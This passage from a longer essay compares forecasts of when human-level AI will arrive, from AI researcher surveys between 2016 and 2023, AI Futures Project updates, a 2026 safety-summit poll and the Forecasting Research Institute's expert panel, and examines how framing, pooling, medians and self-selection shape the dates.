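Part of this may be because AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, including any that AI could arguably do already. Respondents who are asked how many years remain can't give a date in the past, so a task that the 2016 respondents had expected by 2021 could only get a later date in 2023. This can't explain the occupations, which nobody thought AI had already automated.

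### What moved the date

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two surveys. These releases are the obvious explanation for the earlier date, but AI Impacts did not ask respondents to explain their dates, nor did it resurvey the same people, which Zhang's team had done in 2019. The case for this explanation therefore depends on the timing of the releases and on how well other explanations account for the change.

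Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who named years for fixed probabilities, and found that a difference this large would be very unlikely if forecasts had not changed (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.005 for FAOL).

The framing effect was as large as ever, but it can't explain the shift either, because the survey used the same two forms of the question in both years. Among people who named years, the aggregate date for HLMI went from 2051 to 2040. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, it went from 2068 to 2057. Each half moved by 11 years. (The combined date can move by more than either half because it comes from averaging probabilities, not dates.)

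The change in the sample is a more plausible explanation, since four of the six venues were new. However, 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The mix of countries could also have changed. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. But even going from a sample with nobody educated in Asia to one educated entirely there would explain only about 11 of the 13 years, and the mix did not change that much.

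Public alarm about AI seems unlikely to explain the earlier dates. During 2023, prominent people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. If this alarm had driven researchers' answers, their forecasts of disaster would probably have risen too. Instead, the mean probability they gave to HLMI having extremely bad long-run results, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%.

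Unlike Cotra, researchers do not seem to have been persuaded by a new argument. As in 2022, the median respondent gave about even odds that automated research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold. Respondents had not noticed much more acceleration in their own areas, either. Of those surveyed, 60% reported faster progress in the second half of their time in their area, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016.

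That leaves the new systems as the best explanation. The respondents had published at leading venues and were in a better position than almost anyone to follow language models before ChatGPT made them famous. If a product launch moved their median by 13 years, many of them had probably not thought much about what the earlier models implied for the date of HLMI.

### How the same answers give 2073

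Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, changing four things:

1. **Exact curves.** The original gamma curves generally miss at least one of a person's three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.
2. **One question instead of two.** Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and put all the answers in one pool. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations until the two had equal weight.
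3. **The median instead of the mean.** For each future year, he lined up everyone's probabilities and took the middle one, where earlier analyses had averaged them.
4. **A band for disagreement.** Around the resulting curve, he shaded the range that contains the middle half of respondents.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
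| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the FAOL median at 2110, six years earlier than the published figure.)

The choice of curve made almost no difference to the aggregate, even though some of the individual gamma fits were very poor. The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 mainly because Adamczewski pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL. When he applied his method to each separately, the median years were very similar to the originals.

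Using medians instead of means changes the ends of the curve. His curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the two original curves. If he had pooled the answers and kept the mean, the combined curve would have run between the original two and reached 80% between 2110 and 2843.

The three invented researchers from the account of the 2016 survey show why. Carla, David and Eva had medians of 20, 40 and 200 years. David's probability is the middle one in every year, so the median method returns David's curve, which reaches 80% after 93 years, and it would do the same if Eva's median were 20,000 years. The averaged curve takes about 174 years to reach 80% because Eva's low probabilities pull it down.

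Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He would have liked to consider the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters recommend because it gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%, and if they say 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1.0%. The ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. But in almost every year, some respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value forces the geometric mean to 0% or 100% too. The ordinary mean gives extreme opinions too little weight. On these data it behaves roughly as if nobody had given a probability below 10% or above 90%, although half the respondents had been asked for the years in which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

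### Is pooling justified?

Pooling makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event and the 69-year gap comes from wording. Choosing 2047 over 2116 would then be arbitrary, because neither wording is obviously right. Adamczewski also notes that the original team had already pooled answers to the two forms of the question, which gave HLMI dates 17 years apart, so the team can't object to pooling in principle.

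If respondents understood the two questions differently, 2073 is not a forecast for either milestone. The preprint suggests that people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have assumed that FAOL required employers to actually adopt the machines, despite the instructions. The answers give some reason to doubt the explanation about physical work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77, which generally involve little physical work.

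Another result supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

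The reanalysis doesn't undo the shift between the surveys. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, so a pooled date for 2022 would almost certainly have been later than 2073. Comparing 2073 with the unpooled 2060 from 2022 would wrongly suggest that researchers had moved their date 13 years later.

### Why people quote 2047

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave the dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. The press also mostly gave only the HLMI date, as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

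Grace and colleagues had put both dates in their abstract. HLMI may look more like what people mean by AGI, and its date of 2047 is more newsworthy than 2116. Adamczewski thinks that publishing two results encourages readers to pick the one they already believe, and that a single headline figure would prevent this. Even specialists mix up the definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the 69-year gap using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI.

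### How far respondents disagreed

The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average, not the range of expert opinion. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 anything from a 1% to a 60% chance. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%. The raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them, are just as scattered. The last column of this table covers the middle 70% of respondents:

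| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Range, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% | 0% to 30% |

All four medians moved towards earlier arrival after 2016, so the change does not depend on gamma curves or on the choice between means and medians. The two forms of the question also still produce contradictory answers. People who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 30%.

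Respondents' fitted probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of around 40% would describe almost nobody's view. Researchers may not realise how divided they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

Some of this spread may come from how the questions were worded rather than from disagreement. A change of wording can move answers by decades, so Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable or undefined.

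### Criticisms of the survey, and Grace's replies

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the main criticisms on October 31, 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the argument had been about a finding other than the dates, the 5% chance that AI would lead to something like human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines about that figure. Most of Grace's replies defend it, and some of them support the date forecasts less well.

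Only 15% of the people contacted took part. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calculated that payments to respondents came to about $138,000, and suggested instead contacting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the commenter thought the non-response bias might be.

Grace considers a 15% response rate normal or better for such a survey. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the content. In 2022 Grace had also tested invitations with no logo and with various logos, including those of Oxford and two safety organisations,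 and saw no systematic difference in who replied.

AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they tend to expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the aggregate date earlier.

None of this rules out a bias towards people who are excited about AI, which Sarma and colleagues list as a weakness of such surveys. One answer to Christiano's question is that even a modest difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents could matter. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the 85% who did not respond would have given it 40% on average, the figure for everyone would be 41.5%, and the median would fall some years after 2047. Such a difference is much less likely to explain the move from 2060 to 2047, because AI Impacts recruited people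 in a similar way in both years and the response rate barely changed, from 17% to 15%.

**Inconsistent answers.** The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discussed the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions" and took the conflict between the HLMI and FAOL answers as a sign that respondents had not thought hard about the question. Grace concedes most of this, and lists "inconsistent and unreliable" expert predictions first among the survey's real weaknesses. She adds that most answers must be wrong when they are so far apart, though their average could still be good. That is possible because averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as framing effects.

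Few respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% had taken a particular interest in their social impacts. Grace uses these low numbers to show that committed safety advocates can't be dominating the results. She also found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else.

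This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it supports the other charge. If most respondents have no stake in the question because they have hardly considered it, their dates are first impressions. Grace's check also concerns extinction, so it doesn't show whether people who had thought more about timing gave earlier or later dates.

Some critics say that even experts have no valid technical basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Grace replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that guesses from many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She still recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. On that view, the survey supports a statement such as "researchers expect this within decades, and sooner than they did in 2022" far better than it supports the specific year 2047.

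### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" when Grace answered the critics in October 2025, but AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The page describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

The subtitle, which calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but doesn't specify by how much or for which milestone. Any new median would also need careful interpretation, because AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. If that median pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, it could be later than 2047 even if researchers' forecasts had moved much earlier. The 1,580 researchers answered in 2024, so their forecasts can't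 reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

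## 2025 and 2026: safety forecasters around 2030, a broader expert panel at 2050

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 median of 2047 as the most recent forecast from researchers. Safety-affiliated forecasters published new dates every few months. The best-documented of these forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a conference on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of job roles. That spring, a panel that included economists and policy specialists gave 2050 for AGI.

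The panel's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the panel did not take for granted, so the two groups' views may differ by more than 17 years.

### AI 2027 and the later dates of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group concerned with AI risk, published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered the year in the title the most likely one (the mode), but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

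A forecast's mode is earlier than its median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 16% in 2029, with smaller chances after that, the mode (the most likely year) is 2027. The median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

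The group defines AGI as what it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition excludes manual work and doesn't depend on economic growth. The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except the April 2026 row, which applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the group announced that month.

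| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2030 | 2060 |
| December 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 (Kokotajlo), July 2025 (Lifland) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
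| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The older entries are rough. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 dates from the probabilities he had given for arrival by 2040. His 2030 date was for a "point of no return", and Lifland's 2060 date was for TAI. Even so, Kokotajlo's largest revision clearly came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Lifland revised his forecast in stages between 2021 and 2024.

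Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, both moved their forecasts later in 2025, although AI was improving faster than before. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. But he had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be even faster, with AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. That hadn't happened, and none of the new models had brought a very large jump. Kokotajlo broadly agreed after a conversation with Greenblatt and moved his median to the end of 2029.

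Lifland's reasons had more to do with his own methods. In July he corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and accounted for "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from a replacement model.

The group released that replacement in December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also mentions a much cruder method, which extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies. If revenue started at about $20 billion a year and grew 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this method some weight but noted that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

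Several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, then reported that the forecast had moved later, but they compared the old mode with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years later than before, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project mainly revised its dates for an Automated Coder, a milestone that comes before TED-AI. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

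New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much each change contributed. If the time horizon is now $H_0$, the requirement is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

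$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's old figures imply that models will meet his requirement for coding in 66 months, in late 2031. The faster doubling time shortens this to 48 months, and his lower requirement shortens it to about 42, or autumn 2029. So about three-quarters of the change comes from the measured trend and a quarter from Kokotajlo's judgement about what coding requires. The group's actual dates are earlier because in its model the trend can accelerate.

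In August the group put less weight on time horizons because it had become unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that $u-1$ grows exponentially, where $u$ is how many times as fast programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was 2, that $u-1$ doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20.

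The result is sensitive to the current speed-up, which people have measured badly. These dates keep Kokotajlo's other two numbers:

| Current speed-up | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4× | Average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, since they might have to work without it. The employees' estimates were probably too high. Overall, the group's forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

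The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Its dates now assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Only some members had assumed this before. Someone who expects regulation could therefore accept the group's technical judgement and still give a later date.

### The November update

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group and gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters gave TED-AI between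 a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so some of their medians fall before the end of 2027 and others after it.

Their main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

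The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is roughly

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

The group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The authors concluded that the model had been too conservative and estimated the date again in several ways:

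| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
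| Extending the speed-up that workers report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the underlying evidence comes from one company. The model gave the measured result a probability of less than 4%, which is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. The 80% is a guess that METR itself called very uncertain. If the acceleration were only 1.1 times, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, the speed-up due to AI would be 8% by the same arithmetic. Outsiders also can't check METR's claim that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, because METR removed its evidence for this from the public report.

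The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster internal progress and a report confirming it should not have changed anyone's forecast much.

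Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, objected to the step from automated AI research to TED-AI. Tadepalli argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates often accept that AI research might be automated soon, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspected that part of the acceleration came from more computation for experiments, which is separate from the computation used in final training runs.

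Apart from the point about experiments, this objection has little effect on the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it weakens the forecast for TED-AI. TED-AI is much closer than the Superhuman AI Researcher to what researchers and the general public mean by human-level AI.

### Did other forecasters move the same way?

The changes in the AI Futures Project's forecasts during these years were fairly typical of people who publish repeated forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, from about 2023 to April 2026. It treats them all as predicting when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although FutureSearch concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

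From 2023 to 2025, most forecasters in FutureSearch's chart moved their dates earlier. Over the following year, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved earlier. The chart includes Cotra, but FutureSearch doesn't state her date, and the 2040 date she gave in August 2022 shouldn't be treated as her current view.

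FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to name an earlier date next month should already name an earlier one today. The reversals in 2025 and 2026 count slightly in the forecasters' favour, since a long run of revisions in one direction would look more like slow updating.

The fact that so many forecasters moved together is not strong evidence that each move was right, because they were watching the same models and time-horizon measurements and influenced one another. Kokotajlo revised his date after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland attributes a move from 2038 to 2035 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. The chart also doesn't represent AI experts in general, because FutureSearch chose people who publish precise forecasts more than once and whom it considers the forecasters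 with the best records.

### The February 2026 survey of safety leaders

A broader sample of safety-affiliated views comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people prominent in work on existential risk. Before the event, the organisers asked attendees when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They copied much of the wording from the AI Impacts question about full automation of labour (FAOL), including the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

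| | Year with a 25% chance | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 48 | 59 |
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Full range | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |

For 22% of respondents, the milestone was at least as likely as not by 2030, and for 73% by 2035.

The surveyed researchers' 2023 median for FAOL was 2116, 83 years later. The 90% threshold could explain much of the gap. Under the summit's definition, AI can still fail at nearly a tenth of roles, so the hardest jobs, which determine the date for FAOL, have little effect on the summit's date. The summit survey also took place more than two years after the researchers' survey. Nobody has asked the researchers the 90% question, so it is unclear how much the two groups differ on it.

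The five-year spread in the middle half of answers measures how much people differed, not how uncertain each person was. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave artificial superintelligence, a later milestone, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. Their medians were nearly the same, but each left at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century.

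### Who was in the room

Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular set of views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. One critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others said the strongest dissenters from several groups, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, should have been there. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

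The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people worried about it. They disputed the influence of the memos, because attendees had soon voted on which ones were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. They also thought the answers showed a wide range of views.

The organisers' reply about the memos is fairly convincing as far as the dates are concerned. The critics objected mainly to memos about which risks deserve more money, and reading one of those is unlikely to change someone's AGI date by a decade. But the reply doesn't address self-selection, which began years before the conference. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to make a career of preventing AI catastrophe, and people concerned about present-day harms from AI often work in what is called AI ethics and don't attend such events.

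Self-selection can produce a near-consensus within a field even when experts overall are divided. Imagine 1,000 AI experts, of whom 300 have median forecasts before 2040. If 10% of those 300 go into safety work but only 1% of the other 700 do, the safety field gets 30 people with early dates and 7 with late ones. Then 81% of the safety experts hold early dates, compared with 30% of experts overall, although nobody has changed their mind or pressured anyone.

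Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give a higher probability of existential catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The weak correlation is poor evidence that self-selection is also weak, because people who expect AGI late and aren't worried mostly weren't at the conference. Leaving out one end of a population usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

In 2021, when his median was 2060, Lifland generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards short timelines, according to the AI Futures Project. Four years later his median was 2031. The evidence may have been strong enough to persuade him despite his initial wariness, or he may have joined the selected group and absorbed its views. His stated reasons include both test results and time spent with people whose forecasts were earlier.

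### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up a panel that avoids some of these problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asks the same people every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, and policy specialists. At its launch the panel included 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

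In Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute gave a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

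| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| If so, year with a 25% chance | 2039 | – |
| If so, year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2047 |
| If so, year with a 75% chance | 2065 | – |

The 2050 is a conditional date. It says when the experts expect the panel to agree, supposing that it agrees this century at all. To get the plain probability for a given year, multiply by 0.8:

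$$P(\text{by } 2050) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

The unconditional median is roughly 2057, the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That year is about halfway between 2050, when the conditional probability is 50%, and 2065, when it is 75%. The estimate is approximate because the institute reports the median answer to each question, and those answers may come from different people. The unconditional probability by 2039 is about 20%.

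The institute also asked when panellists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would arrive. This makes the forecast easier to score, because the institute can poll its panel, whereas people may never agree on an objective test for AGI. But respondents have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks economists will dispute it for five years should answer 2050, while someone who thinks the panel will mistake an impressive system for AGI should give a date earlier than their own forecast for AGI.

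An earlier question about the panel's future opinions had already caused confusion. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23%. The white paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the text after critics pointed out the difference, but at least one panellist admitted misreading the question. For the AGI question, the institute did ask for a probability, which avoids that error, but some panellists may still have overlooked the part about agreement and answered based on when they expect AGI.

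### Why the panel does not continue the researcher surveys

The panel's 2050 forecast is not directly comparable with the researchers' 2060 and 2047, so it doesn't show that researchers moved back by three years. AI Impacts surveyed published AI authors, while the Forecasting Research Institute selected experts from several professions. The milestones also differ, since HLMI covers physical tasks and must cost less than human labour.

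The mix of professions may matter less than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists. That result comes from the first three waves, before the AGI question, so it doesn't establish that computer scientists alone would also have said 2050. The policy specialists include people from Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the panel isn't fully separate from the safety-affiliated group.

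The panel is better suited to showing how the same people change their minds. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. It repeated the question nine months later, in Wave 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

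Other recent studies of researchers report opinions but no comparable dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. With only 25 people, this split is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to treat "researchers" as a single group, because a survey's result could depend on how many respondents work at those companies.

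In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the figure doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that researchers expect AGI to be far away. A respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years.

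### What could explain the gap between 2033 and 2050

Some differences between the two forecasts make the gap larger than 17 years. The expert panel's plain median is about 2057, and its milestone leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach. One safety leader said that limiting the question to computer jobs would move their date one to three years earlier. Other requirements in the expert panel's question could explain part of the gap. The panel must recognise AGI, and the system must be on sale and beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, not just automate 90% of roles.

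No one has measured these effects, but rough allowances show what it would take for definitions to explain everything:

| Adjustment | Safety leaders | Expert panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2033 | 2050 | 17 years |
| Include the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 | 2033 | 2057 | 24 years |
| Leave out physical work | 2031 | 2057 | 26 years |
| Allow six years for commercial release and for the panel to agree | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
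| Allow ten years for the stricter standard | 2031 | 2041 | 10 years |

The last two allowances are deliberately generous guesses. Ten years for the stricter standard isn't absurd, given that conference attendees in 2018 expected the step from 90% to 99% of tasks to take 25 years. The panel's looser limit on cost would widen the gap again. So definitions might account for more than half of the adjusted gap, but probably not all of it.

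Self-selection explains why people with early dates are concentrated at a safety conference, but not why they disagree with experts elsewhere, so it can't simply account for another part of the remaining gap. It does affect how much weight their agreement deserves, because if 59 people are there partly because they expect AGI soon, their common date is much weaker evidence than it would be from 59 people chosen without regard to their views.

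The groups also disagree about a milestone that they define in the same way, so different definitions of AGI cannot explain this gap. In Wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, the task length would reach eight hours in early 2027, starting from 1.5 hours. The experts' date implies a doubling time of about a year and a half or more, far longer than the historical seven months.

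People who follow AI closely seem to disagree mainly about what happens after AI does well on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil can expect similar benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because Lifland expects automated research to speed up everything else, while Erdil expects automating the rest of the economy to take much longer.

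## How the forecasts that have come due have scored

Forecasts about test results, competition medals and company revenues come due much sooner than forecasts about AGI, so people have already scored dozens of them. Surveyed researchers judged the overall pace of AI fairly well between 2016 and early 2023, but their dates for advanced mathematics were decades too late. Safety-affiliated forecasters did well on most one-year benchmark forecasts and badly on revenue. Some of them overestimated how long a task AI could complete, and others underestimated it.

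None of these resolved questions went to both groups, so their scores come from different tests and don't show which group forecasts better.

### Thirty-two milestones from the 2016 survey

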